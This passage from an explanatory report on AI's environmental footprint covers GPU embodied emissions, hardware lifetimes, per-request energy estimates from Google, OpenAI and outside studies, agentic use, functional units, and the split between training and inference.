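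Their figures also leave out everything except the card. *Green500* (2026) describes an assessment of Kuma, a cluster with 80 H100 servers. The assessment includes the network, storage and spare parts, and it found that manufacturing the cluster emitted 387 tonnes, or 23 grams per GPU-hour over six years of constant use. By Nvidia's figure of 164 kilograms per card, the GPU cards would account for about 3 of the 23 grams. An assessment that covers only the card can therefore miss most of the embodied emissions.

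### Metals and toxicity

The A100 study covers 16 kinds of environmental impact. Manufacture accounts for a small share of GPT-4's carbon footprint but a much larger share of some other impacts. Use dominates in ten categories, including climate change and fossil fuel depletion, but manufacture causes 94% of the cancer-related toxicity, 81% of the nutrient pollution in fresh water and 71% of the depletion of minerals and metals. Much of this comes from the heatsink, which is almost pure copper and causes about 4% of the carbon emissions from making a card but 91% of the cancer-related toxicity.

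The assumed lifetime matters much more in these categories. If the GPUs lasted one year instead of three, manufacture's share of GPT-4's carbon footprint would rise only from 3% to about 9%, but cancer-related toxicity would almost triple. The toxicity results are also less certain than the carbon results. They do not show who is exposed, and they leave out illegal dumping of electronic waste.

In a second study, Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, express training as a number of worn-out GPUs. They divide the arithmetic operations needed to train a model by the number one A100 can perform before it fails. The result depends on the GPU's lifetime and on utilisation, which here means the share of its peak speed that the GPU achieves in training. For GPT-4 they calculate:

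| Utilisation | GPUs lasting 1 year | GPUs lasting 2 years | GPUs lasting 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,800 | 4,400 | 2,934 |
| 35% | 5,029 | 2,515 | 1,676 |
| 50% | 3,520 | 1,760 | 1,174 |

OpenAI trained on many GPUs at once, which used up part of each card's working life but did not destroy the cards. The middle row is closest to the utilisation reported for GPT-4. With one-year lifetimes, that row corresponds to about 7 tonnes of metals that the study classes as toxic. Nearly all of that is copper, which is hazardous mainly during mining and processing.

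The number of operations is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's design. The study's other guesses range from a thirteenth of the figure used here to twice it. The 57 million GPU-hours in the first study equal the full three-year lives of about 2,170 cards, which fits the last column at a utilisation of about 27%.

### Lucie 7B and the ten-year window

Lucie 7B is a small open-weight model from a French consortium, which trained it on Jean Zay, the public supercomputer that also trained BLOOM. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, put its training footprint at 21.1 tonnes of CO2e. They first added up a year's emissions from the part of the machine that holds its 1,456 H100s:

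| Source | Emissions from making it (tonnes) | Years of use assumed | Tonnes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, including GPUs | 748 | 10 | 74.8 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 |
| Power supply equipment | 268 | 25 | 10.7 |
| Cooling equipment | 612 | 20 | 30.6 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | – | – | 18.0 |
| Electricity | – | – | 223.5 |

The machine delivers 11.39 million GPU-hours a year, so the total works out to 36.7 grams per GPU-hour. Lucie used 574,564 GPU-hours. Electricity accounts for 54% of the emissions. The study's figure for manufacture is the other 46%, but this includes the leaks and diesel. Without them, manufacture's share would be 42%. The GPU cards account for only about a ninth of the emissions from making the equipment.

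The study leaves out the building, which is over 50 years old, as well as failed runs and earlier experiments. Its 21.1 tonnes can therefore be compared with the 50.5 tonnes for BLOOM's final run, but not with the total for the whole BLOOM project.

Ten years is a long time for computing hardware. Léobet and colleagues chose it because Jean Zay's operators use GPUs intensively for five or six years and then give them lighter work for several more. The H100s only arrived in 2024, so the ten years are a plan based on how the operators treated earlier machines. Many other studies assume much shorter lives. With a four-year window, the computers would account for 748 ÷ 4 = 187 tonnes a year instead of 75:

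| Years assumed for the computers | Embodied emissions per year (tonnes) | Embodied share | Footprint of training Lucie (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 194 | 46% | 21.1 |
| 6 | 244 | 52% | 23.6 |
| 4 | 306 | 58% | 26.7 |

The shorter window adds 27% to Lucie's footprint, although the model's training is unchanged. The ten-year window also lowers Lucie's footprint by spreading the emissions evenly over the years, even though the computers will do less work in the last four. Spreading the emissions over hours of work would assign more to the intensive years, when Lucie was trained.

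### Why published shares differ

The share of emissions that comes from hardware ranges from 3% to 46% in these assessments:

| Hardware counted | Assumed life | Grid (grams per kWh) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 cards training GPT-4 | 3 years | about 410 | 3% |
| A100 cards training BLOOM | 3 years | 90 | 13% |
| Google TPUs, host computers and buildings (location-based) | 6 years | 366 | 9–11% |
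| The same TPUs (market-based) | 6 years | 135 | 20–26% |
| Jean Zay without its building | 10 years for computers | 21.7 | 46% |

Grid intensity has the largest effect. If Jean Zay's H100s ran on the average American grid, at 384 grams per kWh, their electricity would emit about 3,950 tonnes a year. The embodied share would fall from 46% to 5%, but Lucie's footprint would rise from 21 tonnes to about 209. A high embodied share can therefore reflect a small total. An operator on a clean grid also gains less from still cleaner power and more from keeping its equipment longer.

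The choice of grid figure matters even within one country. Assessments of French training runs use 21.7, 57 and 90 grams per kWh, partly because they cover different years and partly because the highest figure includes imported power and network losses. At 57 grams, the embodied share for Jean Zay would be 25%.

Google's two rows describe the same chips doing the same work. The market-based method gives lower operational emissions, which more than doubles the embodied share. This accounting choice alone may explain why one report gives "about 10%" and another "20–30%".

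Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from which hardware they count. The original BLOOM assessment attributed 22% of the final run's emissions to hardware, compared with 13% in the A100 study, mainly because the BLOOM assessment counted whole servers. Some studies also report embodied emissions as a percentage of operational emissions instead of the total. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of AI-generated content, finds that making GPUs adds 16% to the emissions from running them, or 14% of the total.

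Life-cycle assessments spread embodied emissions over the equipment's life, but company environmental reports typically do not, according to an article from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. A company that is quickly building data centres will therefore report a high embodied share, even if each machine eventually emits far more through its electricity use.

### How long do chips last?

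These calculations assume lifetimes of three to ten years. The five or six years over which technology companies write off their accelerators is also an assumption. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that investors publicly dispute this period. Some think three years is more realistic. They disagree about how long a chip earns enough money to justify its price, not how long it lasts before it breaks.

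Evidence on when chips break is mixed. *From FLOPs to Footprints* considers a lifetime of one to three years realistic for heavily used GPUs. It cites a study that followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for nearly seven years and found an average of about 2.8 years before a failure that needed intervention. It also cites an anonymous Google engineer and Meta's report that faulty GPUs frequently interrupted the training of Llama 3.

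Zeoli (2026) argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that people misread Meta's report. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, but Meta was using 16,384 GPUs, and it counted interruptions rather than replacements. A restart fixes most memory errors. On Delta, an American research cluster, operators replaced only 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. These figures are better evidence of how often GPUs need replacing, though they are based on just six replaced cards. The data cover about two and a half years for the A100s and five months for the H100s, so they can't show how many cards fail in their sixth or eighth year.

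The periods between a chip's launch and its retirement by cloud providers are longer. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 GPUs in September 2026, about ten years after the chip's 2016 launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. Cards installed later would have worked for fewer years. Zeoli reports that chip failure was not the reason in either case.

Six years therefore seems a reasonable assumption for the lifetime of a modern data-centre GPU, and one year looks far too short. It is harder to say how long the largest AI developers keep their GPUs. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) notes that providers have business reasons to keep their replacement schedules confidential.

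### Does replacing models wear out hardware faster?

Providers now replace models much more often than GPUs break, but they need not replace the hardware each time. The same GPU can run a new model once the old one is retired, and older GPUs can take on work that does not need the newest ones. Short model lifetimes therefore add emissions from training, but need not add embodied emissions from replacing hardware.

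Verheyden and Eeckhout, in *Characterizing the Intergenerational Carbon Footprint of AI Infrastructure*, describe it as normal practice to run the newest models on the newest accelerators while older accelerators continue to run older models. They assume this rather than measure it, but there are examples. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a Llama model with 70 billion weights on discarded GPUs that cost $60 each. These cases show that old chips can remain useful, but not how many do.

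Keeping old chips is not always better for the climate, because new ones need less electricity for the same work. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, compared the options for a single server that trains an image-recognition model. They measured the power draw of several generations of GPUs and then calculated what the server would have emitted from 2021 to 2026 with its original 2019 GPU, with one replacement, or with two. In Germany, with the same amount of training each day throughout, the results in kilograms of CO2e were:

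| Workload | Keep the 2019 GPU | Replace it in 2021 | Replace it in 2021 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (GPU initially busy 30% of the time) | 1,956 | 1,958 | 2,146 |
| Heavy (GPU initially busy 90% of the time) | 3,872 | 3,373 | 3,482 |

One replacement cut emissions by 13% under a heavy workload and by nothing under a light one. A second replacement raised emissions slightly in both cases, partly because the study ends every component's life in January 2027, which gives the 2024 GPU only three years to make up for the emissions from its manufacture. Buying a whole new server with each GPU raised emissions under the heavy workload by 51% compared with keeping the old GPU. In Poland, where electricity is dirtier, replacing GPUs under a heavy workload saved up to 1.2 tonnes. In Sweden, manufacture dominated the total, so a more efficient GPU could save little.

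*CarbonSim* (2026), a simulation of hardware upgrades, likewise finds that new hardware may not save enough carbon to offset its embodied carbon when workloads are light or the grid is clean. A large data centre keeps its GPUs busier than most laboratories do, so it would usually have a better case for replacing them.

These savings depend on the workload staying the same. López-Rauhut and colleagues also assumed that the laboratory would use each faster GPU to train more, keeping it busy 90% of the time. Emissions in Germany then rose by 4.7 tonnes, about nine times what the best upgrade had saved. Frequent model replacement probably adds to embodied emissions in a similar way. Developers need more GPU-hours to train each successor, so they buy new chips while the old ones keep running.

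## How much carbon does one use of a model emit?

A short chat request to a popular model uses roughly 0.2 to 0.4 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, which causes about a tenth of a gram of CO2e on an average American grid. A long session with an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, can use over a thousand times as much electricity, mostly because the model reads and writes much more text.

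### What determines the energy of a request

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the GPU's memory. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to load the model's weights and the stored results for all the earlier tokens, so every token uses slightly more energy than the one before.

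In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the energy used to read a prompt and generate an answer, based on the operations a GPU has to perform. It predicted the GPU energy of 13 open-weight models with an average error of 12%. The energy for reading a prompt grows with the square of a model's width (how many numbers represent each token) but only in proportion to its number of layers, so long prompts use especially large amounts of energy on large models. As an answer gets longer, the energy per output token falls at first, because the energy used to read the prompt is spread over more tokens. Beyond a certain length it rises again as stored results accumulate.

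These 13 models use all of their weights for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Their computation depends on the active weights, but the inactive ones still take up GPU memory. In *We open source our CO₂ emissions*, Berget AI, a Swedish company that sells AI services, compared the emissions from a short question on two open-weight models. Kimi K3, a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion weights, emitted about 370 milligrams, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, emitted 42 milligrams. Most of the gap came from the extra hardware the larger model occupies.

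Before they answer, reasoning models write thousands of tokens that users may never see. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget improves accuracy but increases energy use faster. Across a fourfold range of budgets, accuracy per joule peaked in the middle and fell to as little as a third of the peak at the extremes.

The energy used per request also depends on how many users a server handles at once. After loading the weights, a GPU can use them to write the next token for many users. This is called batching, and it reduces the energy per request but can slow each answer down. It helps explain why running a model at home usually takes more energy per token than running it in a data centre, as Adolf (2026) points out in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*. Providers also use energy to keep spare servers switched on for busy periods and to cool all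 of this equipment.

### Google's measurement

The most detailed figure from a large provider is Google's. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power supplied to the servers behind the company's Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of requests. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

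| Component | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle servers | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |

The boundary leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside the data centre. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. This narrower figure is closer to what laboratory benchmarks measure.

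Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams is market-based. The location-based figure would be about three times as high:

market-based: 0.24 Wh × 94 g per kWh + 0.010 g ≈ 0.03 g of CO2e

location-based: 0.24 Wh × 345 g per kWh + 0.010 g ≈ 0.09 g of CO2e

The 0.010 grams come mainly from making the hardware.

Google calculated this median in an unusual way. It ranked the models behind Gemini by their average energy per request, then reported the average for the model that served the middle request. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a few very demanding requests would distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical request, but multiplying it by the number of requests would understate Gemini's total energy use if the demanding requests pull the mean above it.

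The same definition affects the large improvement Google reports. Between May 2024 and May 2025, energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33, which implies a starting point of about 8 Wh. Google attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in its models and 1.4 to keeping its machines busier. Elsworth and colleagues list smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the reasons, so part of the gain probably came from moving requests to them. A user who stayed with one large model may have seen a much smaller reduction.

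Emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44. They fell more than energy use did, mostly because Google bought more clean power. The market-based carbon intensity of its electricity fell from 135 to 94 grams per kWh, while the location-based figure fell only from 366 to 345. Using the location-based figures, emissions would have fallen by a factor of about 35.

### OpenAI's average and an outside estimate

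OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how the company calculated the number or what it covers. It is close to the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated for GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. That estimate was a tenth of an older, often-repeated figure of 3 Wh, which assumed older hardware and too many tokens. Writers were still citing Altman's number in October 2026, although OpenAI had released several new generations of models by then.

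Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy use of 30 models from the outside. They took public measurements of how quickly each model answers and multiplied the time by the power they assumed the servers draw. For a large model, they assumed a server with eight GPUs and a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts, running at about half of that and answering eight requests at once. With cooling, each request accounts for about 0.7 kilowatts while it runs, so an answer that takes two seconds uses about 0.4 Wh. The estimates leave out hardware manufacturing and idle GPUs. Some of the results, in Wh, were:

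| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 10,000 in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.10 | 3.56 | 11.63 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 7.03 | 21.41 | 39.22 |

At the 350 grams per kWh that Jegham and colleagues use for OpenAI's models, the short GPT-4o request emits about 0.15 grams and the long o3 request about 14 grams. The energy estimate behind the o3 figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 Wh, and the paper's summary gives only a figure of over 29 Wh for the most demanding models.

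The results for the two Llama models show a weakness of the method. The models have the same number of weights, yet the older one appears to use about four times as much energy for a medium-length request because its answers arrived more slowly. A slow answer can mean that a server is inefficient, but it can also mean that the server is handling many requests at once, which would reduce the energy per request. The method always assumes eight requests at once, so its estimates don't reflect this difference.

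Pachot and Petit instead scaled Google's 0.24 Wh according to each model's estimated size and the length of the request. For Llama 3.1 70B, they estimated 0.10 Wh for a request with 1,000 input tokens and 550 output tokens. That is about 1/34 of the table's estimate for a request with the same input length, and the shorter output explains only a small part of the gap.

Google's and OpenAI's figures suggest that the lower estimates are more accurate for ordinary chat on the largest services. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, likewise finds that prominent estimates based on non-production conditions overstate energy use by a factor of 4 to 20.

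### Inferring the energy of closed models

No AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). To fill this gap, Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company founded by Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, launched a method called CLEER in September 2026.

CLEER starts with open-weight models, whose energy use anyone can measure. The group tested more than 20 of them on known hardware, in over 2,400 runs, varying the number of simultaneous requests and how it divided each model among GPUs. It then matched each closed model to the open models most similar in performance, chiefly speed, and used their measured power curves to estimate a range for the closed model's energy per token. Because the tests cover many server configurations, CLEER's estimates depend less on a single assumption about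 batching than those in *How Hungry is AI?* But two models can be equally fast for different reasons, and outsiders still have to guess which configuration a provider uses.

The method does not work for Gemini, which runs on Google's own chips, because outsiders have no tool for measuring how much energy those chips use. CLEER's estimates for Gemini start from Google's published figure instead, so neither they nor Pachot and Petit's estimates can be used to check that figure independently.

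The estimated energy for the same task varied by a factor of more than 30 between models. The most capable tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, used nearly four times as much on average as the lightest ones. *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Saporiti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had the highest estimates overall, though the comparison did not yet include the newest models from OpenAI and Google. The cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one in five pairs, so price was an imperfect guide to energy use.

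Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This is compatible with Google's 33-fold reduction because CLEER compares large and small models on the same number of tokens, whereas Google tracked a service that could send its users to more efficient models. Newer models are therefore not necessarily more efficient, so replacing a model with a newer one may not save energy.

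The carbon figures in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* depend heavily on its default settings, which users can change. The defaults are for a data centre that generates its own electricity from gas, at 640 grams per kWh, and has a PUE of 1.45. With these settings, the electricity for Google's median prompt would emit about 0.2 grams, nine times Google's market-based figure for the same servers and work. The emission rate suits data centres with their own gas turbines but is too high for most on the grid.

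The totals also include idle capacity and the emissions from making the hardware and building the data centre. Saporiti lists model development too, but the dashboard's description does not mention it, so it is unclear whether the totals include training.

### The same request on different grids

In October 2026, Berget AI published a method for calculating each request's emissions from the GPU time it takes. *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) applies it to a Kimi K3 request run on identical hardware in four places. The request has 5,000 input tokens and 387 output tokens and uses about 4 Wh.

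| Location | Grid intensity (grams per kWh) | CO2e per request (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8 | 0.38 |
| Ireland | 224 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 337 | 2.5 |
| Texas | 333 | 3.2 |

Hardware manufacturing causes 89% of the request's emissions in Sweden, while electricity causes 90% in Texas. Moving the request from Texas to Sweden removes nearly all the emissions from electricity but leaves about a third of a gram from the hardware. The hardware figure depends on Berget's assumption of about 1,000 kilograms of CO2e per GPU, which is several times the published figures for a card alone. Berget counts refurbished GPUs as zero, so using them would make the Swedish figure much smaller.

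Germany and Texas have almost the same grid intensity, so something else must explain why the request emits more in Texas. Cooling is one factor, since Berget assumes a PUE of about 1.15 in the Nordic countries and up to 1.8 in hot climates. But even at a PUE of 1.8, 4 Wh at 333 grams per kWh comes to only 2.4 grams. Berget's total implies about 2.9 grams from electricity, so the published inputs do not fully reproduce the Texas result.

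Berget sells computing in Sweden and benefits from a comparison that favours Swedish servers. It has published its method, and it corrected the figures on the day of the release, reducing the one for Texas from 3.9 to 3.2 grams. The figures exclude training and use average grid intensities. Berget warns that using marginal intensities may significantly change the result for Sweden.

The 4 Wh figure is about 17 times Google's median. Kimi K3 is a very large model and the prompt is long, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer also lies within Berget's range, though Mistral used yet another system boundary.

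### Why a chat prompt says little about an agent

A chat user typically asks a question and reads the answer, while a coding agent reads files, writes code, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again. At each step, the agent sends the model a new prompt containing the instructions and much of the earlier work. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite median prompt lengths of 750 to 1,050 tokens for ordinary requests and 68,000 for agentic ones.

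By one formula, an agentic request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Servers can store and reuse their results for the repeated part of the prompt, which cuts the energy for reading the prompt by 93%. But the GPU has to load those results for every token it writes, so the request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one.

A session consists of many such requests. Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agentic session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one over 100 times as much. The group based the sessions on public records of chatbot conversations and coding work.

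Individual users can exceed these figures by a wide margin. The author of Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* counted the tokens in his logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and converted them with published energy factors. His median session used about 0.6 kWh:

600 Wh per session ÷ 0.24 Wh per median Gemini prompt = 2,500 prompts

On the average American grid, that session would emit about 230 grams of CO2e, compared with less than a tenth of a gram for the median prompt. Estimates of the session's energy use range from 0.25 to 1.2 kWh, depending on how much energy it takes to reuse stored text, but even the low end equals the energy of more than 1,000 such prompts. The session figures describe one person's use. The factor of 2,500 compares a whole session with a single prompt, so it isn't comparable to the factor of 27, which compares two kinds of session.

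A median can hide this kind of use completely. Suppose that one request in ten becomes agentic and uses 13 times as much energy as the others. The median request stays the same, but total energy use more than doubles:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 13 = 2.2

The Microsoft study reaches a similar conclusion for long reasoning requests. It also estimates that better models, software and hardware could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. Growth in agentic work therefore need not increase total energy use by as much as these ratios imply.

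### Choosing the unit of use

The answer to how much one use emits depends on what counts as a use. In life-cycle terms, this is the choice of functional unit. Bashir and colleagues compare five candidates:

| Functional unit | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Providers already count requests, and users understand them | Treats a one-word answer like a long report, though energy can differ 6- to 25-fold |
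| Output token | Providers already bill by the token, and longer answers count for more | Misses the cost of long reasoning behind a short answer, and does not apply to images or sound |
| Input and output tokens | Also includes the length of the prompt | Adds input tokens whose number may say little about the energy used |
| Device-second (one second of a chip's time) | Follows actual resource use most closely, for any kind of content | Means little to users, and is harder to measure and forecast |
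| Value produced, such as a completed task | Relates emissions to what the user wanted | Is subjective and hard to compare between organisations |

Another problem with measuring value in money is that a model would appear cleaner if its owner charged more for it, even though it used the same electricity.

The choice of unit can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose model A answers directly in 300 tokens, while model B, which is smaller, writes 2,700 hidden reasoning tokens before an answer of the same length. On the same type of GPU and the same grid, A takes 2 seconds of GPU time and emits 0.2 grams, while B takes 6 seconds and emits 0.6 grams. A solves 25% of a set of hard problems, and B solves 90%.

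| Functional unit | Model A (grams) | Model B (grams) | Lower emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 0.20 | 0.60 | A |
| 1,000 output tokens, including hidden ones | 0.67 | 0.20 | B |
| 1,000 visible output tokens | 0.67 | 2.00 | A |
| One device-second | 0.10 | 0.10 | Equal |
| One correct answer | 0.80 | 0.67 | B |

B emits less per token only because it writes so many tokens. Device-seconds are useful for dividing a server's emissions among its users, but they barely distinguish models that run on the same chip. The last row comes closest to what a user wants from the model, but it depends on how difficult the problems are. If both models solved every problem, A would emit a third as much as B per correct answer.

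Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens as the main unit for text-only services, with device-seconds as an additional unit for comparing models. The example suggests that providers should also say whether they count hidden tokens. ISO 14044 requires compared products to perform the same function at the same quality, but comparing models per token or per request does not ensure this.

CLEER ranks models using the same number of tokens for each, so a model that writes ten times as many for the same task is not ranked lower for it. Google's figure for energy per request includes the energy used to generate that extra text, but it can also fall when people ask easier questions.

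## How is the footprint divided between training and use?

Training's share of the footprint depends on whether the total covers one model, one company or the whole industry. Training can account for nearly all the emissions of a research model that few people use. At OpenAI, research and training took about three quarters of the spending on computing in 2024 and probably about half in 2025. Across the industry, inference probably takes more than half of AI computing, but the evidence for the common claim of 80–90% is weak.

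### One model: Mistral Large 2

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises an assessment of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights. It is the most complete assessment that a commercial developer has published for one of its own language models. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and the consultancies Resilio and Hubblo reviewed it. The assessment followed ISO 14040 and 14044, the GHG Protocol's product standard and a French method for "frugal AI". Its electricity figures are location-based.

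The assessment puts the model's emissions up to January 2025 at 20,400 tonnes of CO2e. Its boundary runs from the construction of data centres to users' phones and computers, and leaves out the effects of whatever people do with the answers. Mistral published the shares by stage as a picture, which Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, transcribed. Applying them to the total gives the tonnes in the last column:

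| Stage | Share of CO2e | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Storing training data, developers' laptops | under 1% | under 200 |
| Building data centres | under 1% | under 200 |
| Making, transporting and disposing of servers | 11% | 2,240 |
| Running servers and cooling for training and inference | 85.5% | 17,440 |
| Network traffic | under 1% | under 200 |
| Users' devices | 3% | 610 |

Mistral did not publish separate figures for training and inference, which many readers have missed. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* attributes the whole 85.5% to training, and *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* attributes all 20,400 tonnes to training. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats the total as training plus 18 months of use.

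Mistral's own wording can cause this confusion. Mistral introduces the total as the footprint of training, then says that the model generated it "after 18 months of usage". Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so by January 2025 people had been using it for only about six months. The 18 months may include the model's development.

Mistral also gives a figure for use: a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams, not counting the user's device. This makes it possible to calculate how many answers a given share would require. For use to cause half of the total, the model would have had to give about 9 billion such answers:

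10,200 tonnes ÷ 1.14 g per answer ≈ 8.9 billion answers

For use to make up half of the total, Mistral's model would have had to give about 49 million answers a day over six months, equal to 2% of the 2.5 billion prompts a day that ChatGPT was handling in 2025. A tenth of the total would take about 10 million answers a day. Mistral has not said how many answers the model gave. Half seems high for a much smaller company, but its business customers also send requests through their own software, and outsiders can't count those.

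However, a rough estimate suggests that Mistral Large 2's final training run accounts for only about a quarter of the 17,440 tonnes in the table. The GPUs that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has over three times as many weights, used about 21,000 MWh. Scaling that down by the number of weights and doubling it for other equipment and cooling gives about 13,000 MWh. At 350 grams per kWh, this would emit about 4,500 tonnes. The rest would have to come from experiments, a longer training run, dirtier electricity or use. The published figures therefore fit heavy development with little use about as well as modest development with many users.

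Mistral proposes three indicators for the industry: the total impact of training, the impact of each answer, and the share of the life-cycle impact that comes from inference. It would make the first two mandatory and let companies keep the third private. The third shows how the footprint divides between training and use, which can't be calculated from the first two without the number of answers.

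The division matters less for metals and minerals. Making the servers causes 61% of their depletion, and running them causes 29%.

### A model with few users

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a measurement of BLOOM, the open research model, that put its emissions in service at 19 kilograms of CO2 a day. At that rate, emissions from use would take over seven years to match the 50.5 tonnes from the final training run and its hardware, and almost 18 years to match the 123.8 tonnes from the whole project. After one year, use would account for 12% of a total that included only the final run and its hardware, and 5% of a total that included the whole project.

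The 19 kilograms cover a single deployment of BLOOM. BLOOM is an open-weight model, so other people could also download it and run it on their own machines. The true share of use is higher, though nobody knows by how much. The same problem affects every open-weight model, including Mistral Large 2.

The shares also depend on how efficiently the model is served. When Fernandez and colleagues assumed larger batches for OLMo 2 7B, emissions per request fell, so training and hardware made up a larger share of the total even though neither had changed. A high training share can therefore mean that a model has few users or that the provider serves them efficiently.

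### One company's computers

A company's total includes models it is still developing and experiments that never lead to a release. Google and Meta published the first widely cited figures in 2022. Google put inference at about 60% of the energy it used for machine learning, and Meta put it at about 70% of the power capacity of its AI systems. Both companies were then using AI mainly for services such as search, translation and recommendations, which run all day for billions of people on fairly small models. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that the balance depends on a model's size, its number of users and how often the company has to retrain it.

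Developers of large language models have a different balance. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. On these figures, inference was 31% of the total. The research figure is amortised over several years, which probably explains why Epoch AI elsewhere puts research and training together at about $5 billion. Using that figure, inference's share would be 26%.

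Epoch AI expected OpenAI to spend about $9 billion on research and training in 2025. It reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, which leaves just under $8 billion for inference.

The result changes completely if training means only the final runs. OpenAI is one of the three companies in Epoch AI's estimate that final runs make up 10–23% of research and training costs:

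| What counts as training at OpenAI | Training ($ billion) | Inference ($ billion) | Inference's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research and training, 2024 | 5 | 1.8 | 26% |
| Final runs only, 2024 | 0.5–1.15 | 1.8 | 61–78% |
| All research and training, 2025 (projected) | 9 | 7.7 | 46% |

The first two rows describe the same computers in the same year. A company that counts only inference and final training runs could truthfully say that most of that computing goes to users, even while three quarters of all its computers are used for something else.

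Shares of spending only roughly match shares of electricity use. Epoch AI points out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy less computation, and probably less electricity. Inference servers also sit idle when requests are few. These effects could shift the shares by some percentage points in either direction, but they are unlikely to raise the 26% share to 80%.

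OpenAI may also be unusual. The other two companies in the estimate, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, spend about a tenth as much on computing. Epoch AI suggests that a company at the frontier has to try many research directions because it doesn't know which will work, while one that is catching up can follow ideas that others have already tested. With the same number of users, development could therefore make up a smaller share of the total for a company that is catching up.

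An independent estimate of energy per request fits the 2025 split. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide (Ostrovsky, 2026), estimates that a typical question to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Google and OpenAI report 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, respectively, for inference alone. If the requests are comparable, development adds roughly as much energy per request as inference uses.

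Developers publish very little of the energy data that would settle how the footprint is divided between training and use. *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never disclosed any energy or emissions data.

### Where the "80–90%" claim comes from

Many articles put inference at 80–90% of AI's energy use. A prominent recent source is *Environmental Cost of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the United Nations University's institute for water, environment and health (UNU-INWEH). *UN Scientists*, a page from the UN's information office for Western Europe (UNRIC), repeats the range as a finding of the report.

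The UNU-INWEH report did not calculate the split between training and use. It cites *How Hungry is AI?*, which did not measure training and so can't be the original source either.

In their 2021 paper on training emissions, David Patterson and colleagues at Google quoted two statements from 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Nvidia estimated that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work, and Amazon's cloud division said it made up 90% of demand for machine learning in the cloud. Both companies were selling chips for inference at the time, and neither statement was about the energy used by large language models.

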